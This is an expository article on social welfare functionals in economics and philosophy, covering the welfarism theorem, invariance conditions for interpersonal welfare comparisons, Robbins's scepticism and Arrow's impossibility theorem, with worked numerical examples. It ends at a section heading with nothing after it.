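# Social welfare functions and the information they use

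## How individual welfare is turned into a ranking for society

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks the possible outcomes for a society based on how each member fares in them. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938, and Paul Samuelson developed it in the 1940s, to make explicit the ethical assumptions behind judgements of economic policy. Moral philosophers are also interested in these rules, because each implies a view about when one person's gain makes up for another's loss. The most familiar is the utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's welfare. Other rules give priority to the worst-off person, multiply people's welfare instead of adding it, or give more weight to gains for people who are badly off. Which rules we can use depends on what information about welfare is available, and much of the theory since 1970 has been about that dependence.

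The rules can rank the same options very differently. Suppose Ana and Ben face three options. Option x would give Ana a welfare of 1 and Ben a welfare of 12, written (1, 12). Option y would give them (3, 8), and option z would give them (4, 4).

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Lower number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| y | 3 | 8 | 11 | 24 | 3 |
| z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

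The sum ranks x first and the product ranks y first. Leximin ranks options by their worst-off position and uses the second worst-off only to break a tie. It puts z first, and its full ranking is the exact reverse of the sum's. All three rules use the same facts and correct arithmetic, so choosing between them requires some other justification.

People react differently to the same case, and there are endlessly many cases, so the usual method is to state general conditions, or axioms, that people can assess on their own merits, and then prove which rules satisfy them. The economists d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001) say in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* that this method shows which value judgements are compatible with each other but can't supply a ready recipe for every problem.

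### From preference rankings to welfare numbers

Let N be a finite set of n people and X a set of at least three options. A welfare profile U gives a number U(x, i) for each person i in each option x. A social welfare functional is a rule that turns every admissible welfare profile into a ranking of the options. A ranking has to compare any two options and be transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). The notation x ≿ y means "x is at least as good as y", x ≻ y means "x is better than y", and x ∼ y means that x and y are tied.

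A social welfare ordering is a single ranking of lists of welfare numbers, with one number per person, and it does not depend on which options the lists came from. Unlike a functional, it cannot add up welfare for some profiles and follow leximin for others, or rank x above y because of a feature of x that makes no difference to anyone's number.

Welfare numbers were not the original input. Kenneth Arrow, whose work of 1951 founded the modern theory, gave his rules only each person's ranking of the options, and he proved that under a few modest conditions no such rule avoids making one person a dictator. Rankings leave out a great deal. Ana's ranking in the example runs z, y, x and Ben's runs x, y, z. Now multiply Ana's numbers by ten and divide Ben's by four, which gives x = (10, 3), y = (30, 2) and z = (40, 1). Both rankings are the same as before, so a rule of Arrow's kind has to return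 the same answer as before. Yet Ben is now the worse-off person in every option, the sum picks z, and leximin picks x. (The product still picks y, since rescaling one person's numbers multiplies all the products alike.)

Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) replaced Arrow's individual rankings with numbers, one for each person in each option (Roberts 2006, *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*). Each person's numbers determine their ranking, so Sen's framework contains Arrow's. It also makes room for comparisons between people, which further axioms may allow or forbid. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out a drawback of this generality, which is that somebody has to choose the numbers before any rule can use them, and others may not accept the choice. For instance, if the options are distributions of income, how strongly a utilitarian favours equal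 incomes depends on how quickly the welfare numbers level off as income rises, and rational people can disagree completely about that.

### Why three axioms leave only the lists of numbers

Three axioms are enough to collapse a social welfare functional into a social welfare ordering. Each looks mild.

Unrestricted domain requires the functional to return a ranking for every logically possible welfare profile. A rule that produced a ranking for the table above but not when Ana's number in z rose to 5 would violate this condition.

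Under Pareto indifference, two options are equally good if each person is as well off in one as in the other. Formally, if U(x, i) = U(y, i) for every person i, then x ∼ y. Suppose a city can build a park on either of two sites, and Ana's welfare would be 3 and Ben's would be 8 at either site. Then the two plans are equally good.

Binary independence requires the ranking of two options to depend only on the information about those two. If profiles U and V give everyone the same numbers in x and the same numbers in y, then x ≿ y under U exactly when x ≿ y under V. This excludes relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's numbers to run from 0 at their worst option to 1 at their best, then ranks options by their totals. In the original example, x has a total of 1 and y has a total of about 1.17. If Ana's number in z rises from 4 to 9, the total for y falls to 0.75 while x stays at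 1, so the ranking of x and y reverses even though nobody's numbers in x or y have changed.

The welfarism theorem states that, given unrestricted domain, a functional satisfies Pareto indifference and binary independence if and only if a single social welfare ordering ranks the options in every profile by comparing their lists of welfare numbers. The result was implicit in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977), which assumed a stronger Pareto axiom, and Sen strengthened it in *On Weights and Measures* (1977). Sen's paper also offers a useful interpretation, that an axiom that looks like a principle of judgement also makes some kind of information inadmissible. Pareto indifference excludes any information that isn't in the numbers, and binary independence excludes information about other options, so the ranking of two options can depend only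 on their two lists.

The proof has to show that the ranking of two options depends only on their lists of welfare levels, not on which options they are or on the rest of the profile. Suppose options a and b have the lists (1, 12) and (3, 8) in one profile, and options c and d have those same lists in another. Then c and d must be ranked in the same order as a and b.

When all four options are distinct, one extra profile is enough. In this profile, a and c both have (1, 12), and b and d both have (3, 8). Unrestricted domain ensures that the functional applies to it. Binary independence implies that a and b are ranked as they were in the first profile. Pareto indifference implies that a ties with c and b ties with d, so by transitivity c and d are ranked the same way as a and b. By binary independence, c and d have the same ranking in the second profile.

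The hard case is when the same two options, p and q, trade lists, because p can't have both lists at once. D'Aspremont and Gevers handle it by adding a third option, r, and three intermediate profiles.

| Option | Start | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 12) | (1, 12) | (3, 8) | (3, 8) | (3, 8) |
| q | (3, 8) | (3, 8) | (3, 8) | (1, 12) | (1, 12) |
| r | any | (1, 12) | (1, 12) | (1, 12) | any |

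If p ≿ q at the start, then p ≿ q in profile 1, because the numbers for p and q are unchanged. Since r ties with p there, r ≿ q. The numbers for r and q stay the same in profile 2, so r ≿ q still holds, and because p now ties with q, r ≿ p. The numbers for r and p stay the same in profile 3, where q ties with r, so q ≿ p. The numbers for p and q do not change between profile 3 and the end, so q ≿ p there too. Each step also holds in reverse, so p ≿ q at the start exactly when q ≿ p at the end. The ranking of (1, 12) relative to (3, 8) is therefore the same whichever option each list belongs to.

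We can now define the ordering of lists. One list is at least as good as another if, in some profile, an option with the first list ranks at least as high as an option with the second. By the argument above, the choice of profile and options makes no difference. The ordering is transitive because, for any three lists, unrestricted domain guarantees a profile in which three options have exactly those lists, and the functional's ranking of those options is transitive. This is also why X needs at least three members.

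### Objections to the theorem, and what the numbers may stand for

Samuelson objected to comparing profiles. He held that welfare economics deals with the preferences people actually have, which form a single profile. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) describes how several economists responded in the 1970s by rebuilding the theory around one preference profile and requiring variety among the options instead. The options are varied enough if, for example, some differ only in how much of one good each person gets, people care only about their own share, and each share can be small, medium or large. But the rebuilt theory still needs a neutrality condition, which requires options with the same lists of individual welfare to be treated the same, and Samuelson rejected that as well.

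Sen also objected to welfarism, for a reason that doesn't depend on how many profiles there are. d'Aspremont retells Sen's 1979 parable. A rich person has a welfare of 10 and a poor person 4, and many people would favour a redistributive tax that changed this to 8 and 7. In a second case, a cheerful, healthy motorcyclist rides past a sick and miserable pedestrian, again with welfare of 10 and 4. If the motorcyclist instead falls into a ditch, the pedestrian, who had no part in the accident, enjoys the sight so much that the numbers become 8 and 7. If the tax is an improvement, then by the theorem so is the accident. The sum, the product and leximin all rank both as improvements.

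Someone who finds this repugnant must give up one of the axioms, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, narrow the choice. They let profiles record facts other than welfare, such as whether there is a free press or whether a person works hard, and they apply binary independence only where two profiles agree on those facts as well as on welfare. Independence alone then no longer prevents the other facts from affecting the ranking, but the theorem still holds. Pareto indifference is therefore the axiom to reject. Someone who welcomes the tax and deplores the accident must, somewhere along a chain of comparisons like the one in the proof, rank one option above another although nobody is better off in it. Blackorby and colleagues consider this a serious drawback. They cite the philosopher Robert Goodin's principle that an option is better only if it is better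 for at least one person, and warn that without it society may make "empty gestures" which benefit no one.

How serious this drawback is depends on what the welfare numbers measure. If they measure pleasure, the pedestrian's glee counts in full, and Sen's objection seems to me hard to escape.

If the welfare numbers reflect a fuller account of how well a person's life is going, the glee may count for little or nothing. The accident is then (8, 4), and any rule that penalizes a loss to one person when no one gains ranks it below the uneventful ride. Blackorby and colleagues, who defend welfarism, accept that its axioms lose much of their appeal without a comprehensive account of well-being.

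The mathematics doesn't require the numbers to measure felt utility. d'Aspremont and Gevers prefer the neutral term "individual evaluation", and say the numbers could summarise life expectancy, a person's "doings and beings" or the set of opportunities open to someone. They could also be an index of primary goods or capabilities. The proof stays the same, but the axioms may become harder to believe. If the numbers measure income, for example, Pareto indifference makes two options equally good whenever each person has the same income in both, even if half the population is ill in only one of them.

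### Axioms for ranking lists of numbers

The theorem reduces the problem to lists, which makes the remaining axioms easy to state. In the table, u and v are lists, and uᵢ is person i's number in u.

| Axiom | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | If uᵢ > vᵢ for every i, then u ≻ v | (4, 9) ≻ (3, 8) |
| Strong Pareto | If uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every i and uⱼ > vⱼ for some j, then u ≻ v | (3, 9) ≻ (3, 8) |
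| Anonymity | If v is a reordering of u, then u ∼ v | (1, 12) ∼ (12, 1) |
| Separability | (a, c) ≿ (b, c) exactly when (a, c′) ≿ (b, c′), where c and c′ are the numbers of unaffected people | (1, 12, 5) and (3, 8, 5) stand in the same order as (1, 12, 50) and (3, 8, 50) |
| Continuity | If lists u¹, u², … approach u and each is ≿ v, then u ≿ v; likewise if v is ≿ each | If (3 + t, 8) ≿ v for every t > 0, then (3, 8) ≿ v |
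| Pigou–Dalton | If uᵢ < uⱼ and 0 < t ≤ (uⱼ − uᵢ)/2, moving t from j to i gives a list ≿ u | (4, 7) ≿ (3, 8) |

Weak Pareto ranks an option higher when everyone is better off in it, while strong Pareto does so when at least one person is better off and no one is worse off. Leximin satisfies both axioms. The simpler maximin rule satisfies only the weak one, because it compares only the worst-off positions and so treats (3, 9) and (3, 8) as a tie.

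Anonymity means that the ranking does not change when people swap welfare numbers. Someone might object that Ben works harder than Ana and deserves more. Blackorby and colleagues answer with a weaker axiom, which requires the ranking to stay the same only when Ben and Ana swap both their welfare numbers and how hard they work. The only thing this rules out is favouring Ben because of his identity. Combined with the welfarism axioms, it still yields an anonymous ordering.

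Separability requires that people whose welfare is the same in both options do not affect how the two are ranked. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, note that strong Pareto already implies this for two people, so the axiom adds a restriction only when there are three or more. Suppose a third person, Cal, joins the example, and a rule gives weights of 3, 2 and 1 to the worst-off, middle and best-off positions. If Cal is at 5 in both options, the rule ranks y above x, by 27 to 25. If Cal is at 50 in both, it ranks x above y, by 77 to 75. The rule violates separability because the ranking depends on Cal's level of welfare, even though the choice between x and y does not affect Cal. D'Aspremont and Gevers also point out a practical advantage of separability: an observer who accepts it need not settle exactly who belongs to the society, as long as everyone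 affected is included.

Continuity guards against small measurement errors having large effects on the ranking. Leximin violates it. Leximin ranks (4.01, 4.01) above (4, 9), and would do the same if 4.01 were replaced by any number above 4, however close, but it ranks (4, 4) below (4, 9).

Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person does not make things worse, provided that no welfare is lost and their order is not reversed. The sum satisfies this only by indifference, since (3, 8) and (4, 7) both add up to 11, whereas the product and leximin both count the move from (3, 8) to (4, 7) as an improvement. The principle does not apply to the choice between y and z, because going from (3, 8) to (4, 4) takes 4 from Ben and gives Ana only 1, so most of the welfare taken from Ben is lost.

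On lists of positive numbers, the sum and the product satisfy every axiom in the table, and leximin satisfies all but continuity. The axioms therefore can't settle what Ana and Ben should do. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that the choice between the utilitarian rule and leximin depends on which comparisons of welfare between people are meaningful. They characterised the two rules by sets of axioms that conflict only on this point.

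## Which comparisons of welfare count as meaningful

The utilitarian rule relies on comparing people's gains and losses, while leximin relies on comparing how well off they are. Before accepting either comparison, we need to know which features of the welfare numbers are facts about people and which come only from the choice of scale. Temperature raises the same problem. If it is 10°C in Oslo and 20°C in Rome, Rome's number is twice Oslo's, but in Fahrenheit the numbers are 50 and 68, so it makes no sense to call Rome twice as warm. Two other statements hold on both scales. Rome is warmer than Oslo, and a rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 20°C to 25°C. (In Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees.)

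### Sen's method

Sen applies this test to welfare in three steps. He first specifies which statements about welfare are meaningful. He then identifies every way of rewriting the welfare numbers that doesn't change which of those statements are true. Finally, he requires the social ranking to stay the same under every such rewriting. Economists call this requirement an invariance condition.

In Arrow's framework, the only meaningful statements are that a person is better off in one option than in another. Ana's numbers in x, y and z could then be 1, 2 and 100 instead of 1, 3 and 4.

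Two profiles U and V carry the same information if exactly the same meaningful statements are true in both. The functional must then give them the same ranking. Roberts describes this as dividing all possible profiles into groups, with one ranking for each group. For this division to work, the permitted rewritings must include leaving the numbers unchanged, a reverse for every rewriting, and the combined result of any two rewritings made in a row.

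The third step follows from the principle that we should judge like cases alike, which Sen (1986) traces back to Kant in *Information and invariance in normative choice*. If two profiles differ only in meaningless ways, we have no basis for ranking the options differently. Every procedure ignores some information, and an invariance condition makes the omission explicit. Majority voting, for example, uses people's votes but does not directly take into account their prosperity or how strongly they care, as Sen (2011) points out in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*.

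A comparison of welfare may be left out either because it is meaningless or because nobody has the facts needed to make it. Roberts stresses the difference because we can try to estimate missing facts only if the comparison has a meaning.

In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (2016), Morreau and Weymark trace the tools to the theory of measurement, including work by the psychologist S. S. Stevens in 1946. They also argue that facts about measurement alone do not justify the third step. For welfare, d'Aspremont and Gevers consider Kevin Roberts's 1980 work the best explanation of the rewritings. In 1991 Walter Bossert instead started from a list of the meaningful statements and worked out which rewritings preserve them. His approach makes it easier to see what adopting a condition commits someone to.

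### The main classes

The table lists seven classes of rewriting. A subscript on a, b or φ means it can differ from person to person. Here b is always positive, and φ is any strictly increasing function, so it keeps numbers in the same order. The statements are about x = (1, 12), y = (3, 8) and z = (4, 4).

| Class | Rewriting | Example of a meaningful statement | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual increasing (ordinal non-comparability) | φᵢ(uᵢ) | Ana is better off in y than in x | Two judges rank different contestants, and nothing links their lists |
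| Individual affine (cardinal non-comparability) | aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ | Ana gains twice as much from x to y as from y to z | Two thermometers have different, unknown scales |
| Individual shifts with a common unit (unit comparability) | aᵢ + buᵢ | From x to y, Ben loses twice as much as Ana gains | Two climbers record their heights in metres, each above a different, unknown starting point |
| Common increasing (level comparability) | φ(uᵢ) | Ana is worse off than Ben in x | One judge ranks all the contestants in a single list |
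| Common affine (full cardinal comparability) | a + buᵢ | The gap between Ana and Ben is 2.2 times as large in x as in y | All thermometers show Celsius, or all show Fahrenheit |
| Individual rescaling (a separate ratio scale for each person) | bᵢuᵢ | Ana is three times as well off in y as in x | Ana's lengths are in one unknown unit and Ben's in another |
| Common rescaling (a common ratio scale) | buᵢ | Ben in y is twice as well off as Ana in z | All lengths are in centimetres, or all are in inches |

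The statements that count as meaningful determine which formulas can be used to rewrite welfare numbers. Under full cardinal comparability, the ratio of any two differences in welfare is meaningful, so a rewriting must preserve it. Suppose a rewriting turns 1 into 5 and 12 into 27. The difference between 1 and 4 is 3/11 of the difference between 1 and 12, and this fraction must stay the same. The new numbers for 1 and 12 differ by 22, so 4 must become 5 + 6 = 11. The same calculation turns any number u into 3 + 2u. Once two numbers have new values, all the others follow, just as the values given to the freezing and boiling points of water fix a temperature scale.

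Knowing the order of the differences would not be enough. If utilities of 1, 2 and 4 become 1, 2 and 5, the differences stay in the same order, but no formula of the form a + bu turns the first set of numbers into the second.

The utilitarian rule needs more information than the order of people's gains and losses by size. Suppose that in a move from option p to option q, Ana gains 5, Ben loses 4 and Cal loses 3. Total welfare falls by 2. If Ben and Cal lose only 2 and 1, it rises by 2. In both cases Ana's gain is the largest change, followed by Ben's loss and then Cal's. Roberts proves that if only this order is available, and only for the two options being compared, the only non-dictatorial rule that respects unanimous preferences adds up the welfare of two people and ignores everyone else.

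A further option, r, can supply what is missing. Suppose Ben is better off in r than in p by exactly the amount that Cal loses in moving from p to q. Then the difference between Ben's welfare in r and in q equals his own loss plus Cal's, and comparing it with Ana's gain shows whether total welfare is higher in q than in p. With enough options of this kind, a ranking of gains determines a common unit. Roberts remarks that few people have noticed the drawback, which is that the choice between p and q now depends partly on facts about r. Unit comparability, as defined in the table, assumes the common unit from the start.

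### Testing the three rules

The running example shows how the sum, the product and leximin respond to different rewritings.

| Rewriting | x | y | z | Sum picks | Product picks | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 12) | (3, 8) | (4, 4) | x | y | z |
| Multiply Ana's numbers by 10 | (10, 12) | (30, 8) | (40, 4) | z | y | x |
| Add 10 to Ana's numbers | (11, 12) | (13, 8) | (14, 4) | x | x | x |
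| Take the square root of every number | (1, 3.46) | (1.73, 2.83) | (2, 2) | y | y | z |
| Add 10 to every number | (11, 22) | (13, 18) | (14, 14) | x | x | z |
| Double every number | (2, 24) | (6, 16) | (8, 8) | x | y | z |

Multiplying Ana's numbers by 10 makes her gains count ten times as much in the sum, so the sum is now highest at her best option. Ben now has the lower number in y and z (8 and 4), so leximin switches to x, where the lower number is Ana's 10. The product is still highest at y.

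If we add 10 to Ana's numbers, every total rises by 10, so the sum's ranking stays the same. Leximin switches to x because Ben is now the worse-off person in y and z, while in x Ben has 12 and Ana now has 11 instead of 1. The product also switches to x. It depends on proportional changes, and moving from x to y used to triple Ana's welfare but now raises it by only 18 per cent.

Taking square roots compresses high numbers more than low ones. This makes Ben's gains look smaller, so the sum switches from x to y, but it doesn't change who is worse off, so leximin still picks z. Adding 10 to everyone's number changes only the product's choice, and doubling every number changes none of the choices.

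A rule violates an invariance condition if it fails even one test, so passing one test doesn't show that it satisfies the condition. The product passes the square-root test because multiplying the square roots of two numbers gives the square root of their product. It still violates the condition for common increasing rewritings, because adding 10 to everyone's number is also such a rewriting and can change how the product ranks two outcomes.

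A proof that a rule satisfies a condition must cover every rewriting in the class. For the sum, rewriting each uᵢ as aᵢ + buᵢ multiplies the difference between two totals by b, because the shifts aᵢ cancel out. For the product, rewriting each uᵢ as bᵢuᵢ multiplies every option's product by the same number, b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ. For leximin, applying the same increasing function to everyone's numbers keeps them all in the same order, so every comparison of positions has the same result.

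### Why more information allows more rules

The more statements we accept as meaningful, the fewer rewritings preserve all of them. Richer information therefore makes the invariance condition a weaker axiom, since it covers fewer cases and more rules satisfy it.

If we leave out ties, Ana and Ben can each rank three options in six ways. Under non-comparability, the information consists of their two separate rankings, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible cases. Under level comparability, it consists of one ranking of six positions (Ana in x, Ben in x, Ana in y and so on), which has 720 possible orders. A rule that compares levels can therefore distinguish twenty times as many cases. For n people and s options, d'Aspremont and Gevers give the two numbers as (s!)ⁿ and (ns)!, where s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1. They compare non-comparability to having a separate contour map for each person. Each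 map shows which way is uphill, and level comparability adds information about how the maps fit together.

The classes form three chains. Each class permits all the rewritings of the class before it, and more.

- buᵢ → a + buᵢ → φ(uᵢ) → φᵢ(uᵢ)
- buᵢ → a + buᵢ → aᵢ + buᵢ → aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ → φᵢ(uᵢ)
- buᵢ → bᵢuᵢ → aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ → φᵢ(uᵢ)

If a rule satisfies the condition for one class, it also satisfies the condition for every class to the left on the same chain. Some pairs of classes, such as level comparability and unit comparability, never appear on the same chain because each includes information that the other leaves out. Taking the square root of everyone's numbers is a common increasing rewriting but not an individual shift, while adding 10 to Ana's numbers alone is an individual shift but not a common increasing rewriting.

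In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers considered the argument for leximin that comparing levels of welfare requires less information than comparing gains. They thought this saving was illusory, because they considered full cardinal comparability, which includes both kinds of comparison, the only natural assumption once we allow comparisons between people at all. The chains don't support the argument either, because neither kind of information is part of the other. In their later survey, they are more sympathetic to unit comparability, which may appeal to someone who wants to concede as little as possible. They also warn that richer information lets an observer make finer distinctions but misleads the observer more easily when it is unreliable.

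Even full cardinal comparability doesn't show whether a society is destitute or rich, because adding the same amount to everyone's welfare is a permitted rewriting. It also prevents a rule from becoming more averse to inequality as inequality grows, as an example from Roberts shows. Suppose a rule treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Halving every number's distance from 10 is a permitted rewriting, so (9, 12) must also be as good as (10, 10). Doubling the distances shows that the same is true of (6, 18). In each case one person gains twice as much welfare as the other loses. If that rate of exchange is just enough to justify a small departure from equality, it must be just enough to justify a large one.

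### Two distinctions that make no difference

A social welfare ordering can use no more information under cardinal non-comparability than under ordinal non-comparability. Cardinal non-comparability does add information about how large Ana's gains are relative to each other. But comparing two gains for the same person takes at least three of that person's welfare numbers, and under binary independence we can use only two when we rank a pair of options.

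Blackorby and Bossert turn this into a short proof. Squaring everyone's numbers changes Ana's numbers in x and y from 1 and 3 to 1 and 9, as the affine formula 4u − 3 would. It changes Ben's from 12 and 8 to 144 and 64, as the formula 20u − 96 would. A straight line can always be drawn through two points, and it slopes upwards if the rewriting is increasing. So whatever an individual increasing rewriting does to two lists, some individual affine rewriting does too. An ordering that satisfies the condition for one class therefore satisfies it for the other, so the two classes allow the same rules.

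The second distinction concerns a class missing from the table, in which people's scales have a common starting point but separate units, so that the rewriting is a + bᵢuᵢ. The economist Avinash Dixit noticed that this class doesn't work in the same way as unit comparability, its apparent mirror image, because reversing such a rewriting usually requires a different shift for each person. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the resulting condition is equivalent to cardinal non-comparability.

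The proof combines two steps. For instance, the first step might change each of Ana's numbers u to 1 + u/20 and each of Ben's to 1 + u/10. The second then multiplies Ana's new numbers by 20 and Ben's by 10, and subtracts 10 from both. Apart from the rescaling, each step shifts both people's numbers by the same amount, yet together they change Ana's numbers to u + 10 and return Ben's to u. A common starting point therefore doesn't let us compare people if we are free to move it.

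### What a fixed zero adds

If the zero of each person's welfare scale is fixed, the ratio between that person's welfare levels in two alternatives is meaningful. Binary independence therefore allows a ranking to depend on proportional gains. This is why the product of welfare levels can rank alternatives even when each person's welfare is measured in a separate unit, although the sum and leximin cannot.

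d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that this class still contains one comparison between people, because everybody's zero has the same significance. Zero could stand for the worst outcome for each person, for example, and that need not be the same outcome for everyone. They also restrict the class to numbers of the same sign. We can divide one firm's profit by another's, but dividing a profit by a loss doesn't tell us much.

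A fixed zero is useful even when ratios of welfare are not meaningful. If zero is a poverty line, we can rank options by how many people fall below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that this head-count rule does not compare people's levels or gains, although the version it describes breaks ties using one fixed person's preferences. The entry describes the rule as less compelling than maximin or the utilitarian rule, with good reason, since it ignores how far below the line anyone is.

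Some rules that give extra weight to the worse off also depend on where zero is. One such rule adds up the square roots of people's welfare. In the example, the totals are 4.46 for x, 4.56 for y and 4.00 for z, so the rule picks y. If we add 10 to everyone's welfare, the totals become 8.01, 7.85 and 7.48, so the rule picks x. Doubling everyone's welfare multiplies all the totals by the square root of 2 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The rule therefore works with a common ratio scale but not with full cardinal comparability.

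The Kolm–Pollak rules, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, show the opposite pattern. They rank options by the sum of −e^(−γu), where γ is a positive constant. Adding 10 to everyone's welfare multiplies each total by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same, but changing the unit can reverse it. With γ = 0.1, the rule picks y in the example, but it picks x if all the numbers are halved. These rules need a class that permits only common shifts, a + uᵢ, and therefore treats the size of a gain as meaningful in itself. Common shifts and common rescaling give the two weakest invariance conditions in d'Aspremont and Gevers's classification, and neither is weaker than the other.

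### Which rules survive

The table below shows which rules satisfy each condition, with the product restricted to positive numbers. Dictatorship, which always follows one named person's ranking, satisfies every condition because it never compares people.

| Permitted rewriting | Sum | Leximin | Product | Other rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual increasing, φᵢ(uᵢ) | No | No | No | Only dictatorships, given weak Pareto |
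| Individual affine, aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ | No | No | No | Only dictatorships, given weak Pareto |
| Individual shifts with a common unit, aᵢ + buᵢ | Yes | No | No | Sums with a fixed weight for each person |
| Common increasing, φ(uᵢ) | No | Yes | No | Maximin, and rules that consider only some other position, such as the best-off |
| Common affine, a + buᵢ | Yes | Yes | No | Sums with a weight for each position, such as 3, 2 and 1 from the worst-off up |
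| Individual rescaling, bᵢuᵢ | No | No | Yes | Products with a fixed exponent for each person |
| Common shifts, a + uᵢ | Yes | Yes | No | Kolm–Pollak rules |
| Common rescaling, buᵢ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sums of powers of welfare, such as square roots |

From the 1930s many economists believed that comparisons of welfare between people had no scientific basis, and therefore that only the information in the first row was available (Sen 1999, *The Possibility of Social Choice*).

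## The view that people's welfare cannot be compared

The best-known argument that people's welfare cannot be compared comes from the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932), who was attacking a popular case for redistribution. The law of diminishing marginal utility says that the more of something a person has, the less that person values a little more of it. An extra pound therefore seems to be worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving pounds from rich to poor should raise total welfare, as long as production doesn't suffer. Robbins accepted the law but rejected this inference, because the law describes how one person values extra income at different levels of income, whereas the inference requires a comparison between two people.

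Robbins argues that observation cannot settle disagreements about whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. If two economists disagree about whether Ana prefers y to x, they can ask her, or offer her both and watch which she chooses. If they disagree about whether Ana gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than Ben gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because Ana and Ben may each claim to get more, and neither can look into the other's mind. A blood test would not measure their satisfaction either. Robbins imagines someone from another civilisation who insists that members of a high caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a low one. He thinks we could not refute this view, even if we called it hateful.

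William Stanley Jevons had noticed the same gap in the 1870s, in a passage that *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart 2016) quotes. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but nobody could discover the difference if it were the same in every direction. In the notation used here, if we multiply all of Ana's numbers by 1,000, she still makes the same choices.

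Robbins did not conclude that governments should avoid such comparisons. He said that people in Western democracies agree, for tax purposes, to treat everyone as equally capable of satisfaction, and that they can defend this as convenient or as a moral principle, but not as a scientific finding. His later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reprinted in 1997, describes the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender".

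Keeping comparisons out of policy as well requires the further premise that a public ranking should not rest on an observer's guess about who feels more. D'Aspremont and Gevers find a premise of this kind in Bergson, who held that a public official's only aim is "to implement the values of other citizens". Arrow agreed with that description of the official's task.

### Arrow's theorem for welfare functionals

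Even without comparisons, we can say that an option is better if someone gains and no one loses. But this test can't rank x, y and z, because every move between them makes either Ana or Ben worse off. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow saw no reason to consider only changes that injure nobody, unless we think the status quo is sacred. Nicholas Kaldor had proposed a less strict test, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. But Tibor Scitovszky showed that this test can favour x over y and also y over x.

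Majority voting has a similar defect. In Arrow's illustration, three voters choose between disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers cold war to hot war to disarmament, and the third prefers hot war to disarmament to cold war. Majorities prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament, so majority voting produces no ranking.

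Arrow proved that the trouble is general. Call a person a dictator if society ranks one option above another whenever that person is better off in it, whatever happens to everyone else. For a finite group of two or more people and at least three options, no social welfare functional satisfies all of these conditions:

- unrestricted domain
- binary independence
- weak Pareto
- no dictator
- invariance under individual increasing rewritings (ordinal non-comparability)

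Sen proved in 1970 that we can't escape the theorem by learning how strongly each person prefers one option to another, in addition to how they rank the options. The theorem still holds if we replace the last condition with invariance under individual affine rewritings, which preserve the relative sizes of each person's own gains. As we saw, a social ranking can't use this extra information under binary independence.

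For two people the proof is short if we also assume Pareto indifference, since the welfarism theorem then gives us a single ordering of lists. Compare x = (1, 12) with y = (3, 8). Ana does better in y and Ben does better in x. Suppose the ordering puts y first. Consider a second choice, between (1, 12) and (1.001, −1000), where the second list gives Ana almost nothing extra and Ben over a thousand less. An affine rewriting turns Ana's 1 and 3 into 1 and 1.001, and another turns Ben's 12 and 8 into 12 and −1000. Neither changes any meaningful information, so the ordering must again put the list that is better for Ana first. We can rewrite the numbers in this way to match any conflict between the two, so the ordering always follows Ana's welfare, however little she gains.

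Ana also gets her way when Ben's welfare is the same in both options. For example, (3, 8) beats (2, 9) because Ana wins conflicts, and (2, 9) beats (1, 8) because both people are better off, so (3, 8) beats (1, 8). Ana is therefore a dictator. If the ordering had put x first, Ben would have been the dictator.

Treating x and y as tied also fails. Every conflict between Ana and Ben would then be a tie, so (1, 12) and (2, 13) would both tie with (3, 8), and hence with each other. Weak Pareto rules this out because both people are better off in (2, 13). With more than two people, the proof is longer. The first step is to show that some group wins every conflict with the others, and the second is to narrow that group to one person.

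### What happens if we insist on impartiality

Weak Pareto and a ban on dictators are modest demands. Most people would also want anonymity, which the sum, the product and leximin all satisfy. If a single ordering of welfare lists ranks the options, anonymity and non-comparability together imply that all options are equally good.

Anonymity implies that (1, 12) ties with (12, 1). Ana gains and Ben loses in moving from the first to the second. As in the proof above, we can rewrite these numbers to match any other conflict between Ana and Ben, so every conflict is a tie, which already makes x, y and z equally good.

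The same is true when there is no conflict. Both people are better off in (4, 9) than in (3, 8). But (5, 0) is better for Ana and worse for Ben than either of these, so it ties with both, and by transitivity they tie with each other. For any two lists, we can find a third that is better for Ana and worse for Ben than both, so all lists tie. In a larger society, we get the same result by changing two people's numbers at a time.

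Arrow reaches a similar point in the 1950 proof without assuming anonymity. If neither of two people is a dictator, society must be indifferent whenever their interests conflict, which soon leads to a contradiction.

This result is awkward for anyone who refuses to compare people's welfare out of fairness. If we treat everyone alike and keep the other axioms, we can't say that one option is better than another even when it is better for everyone.

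### Dropping binary independence

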